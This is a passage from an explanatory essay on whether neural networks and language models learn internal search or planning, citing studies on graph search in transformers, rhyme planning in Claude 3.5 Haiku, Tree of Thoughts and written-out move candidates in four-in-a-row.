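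Hubinger and colleagues had anticipated this difficulty. Training improves a network gradually, so it may never find a good search procedure if a half-built version is useless. Wentworth's compactness and Vendrov's limited computation are not enough to predict what training will produce, because the result also depends on whether each step towards a search procedure improves the network's performance.

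A model can solve a path-finding problem without comparing several paths. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* cites earlier work that found a mechanism for working backward from the goal in a transformer trained on trees, which are networks whose branches never rejoin. In a tree, only one path leads back from the goal to the start, so working backward has a branching factor of 1. Such a model searches in the broad sense if it works for any goal in the tree, but it doesn't need to compare candidates.

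There is some evidence that language models keep alternatives open. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) found that models retained information about correct continuations they didn't use. How far ahead the models planned depended on the task.

Retaining an alternative is different from using it to choose, so *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes information that is merely compatible with planning from information that changes the output when researchers alter it. In a 2025 study by Anthropic, Claude 3.5 Haiku seemed to represent "rabbit" and "habit" as possible rhymes before it began the second line of a couplet. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit". This is fairly direct evidence of planning with at least two candidates.

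Much of the search that language models do takes place outside the network. According to *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), research on language agents, which are models that take actions as well as write text, has mostly added search while the model is running. For example, Tree of Thoughts has a model write several possible next steps, judge them and continue from the best.

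A transformer that writes down an intermediate result and reads it back can apply the same computation many times, even though each pass has a fixed number of layers, which weakens Vendrov's point about recurrent networks. A developer can also see and count the candidates it writes down, which nobody can do with the thoughts of a chess Master. But the count may mislead, because the models that Chen and colleagues studied wrote out long lines of play in four-in-a-row and mostly ignored them when choosing a move.
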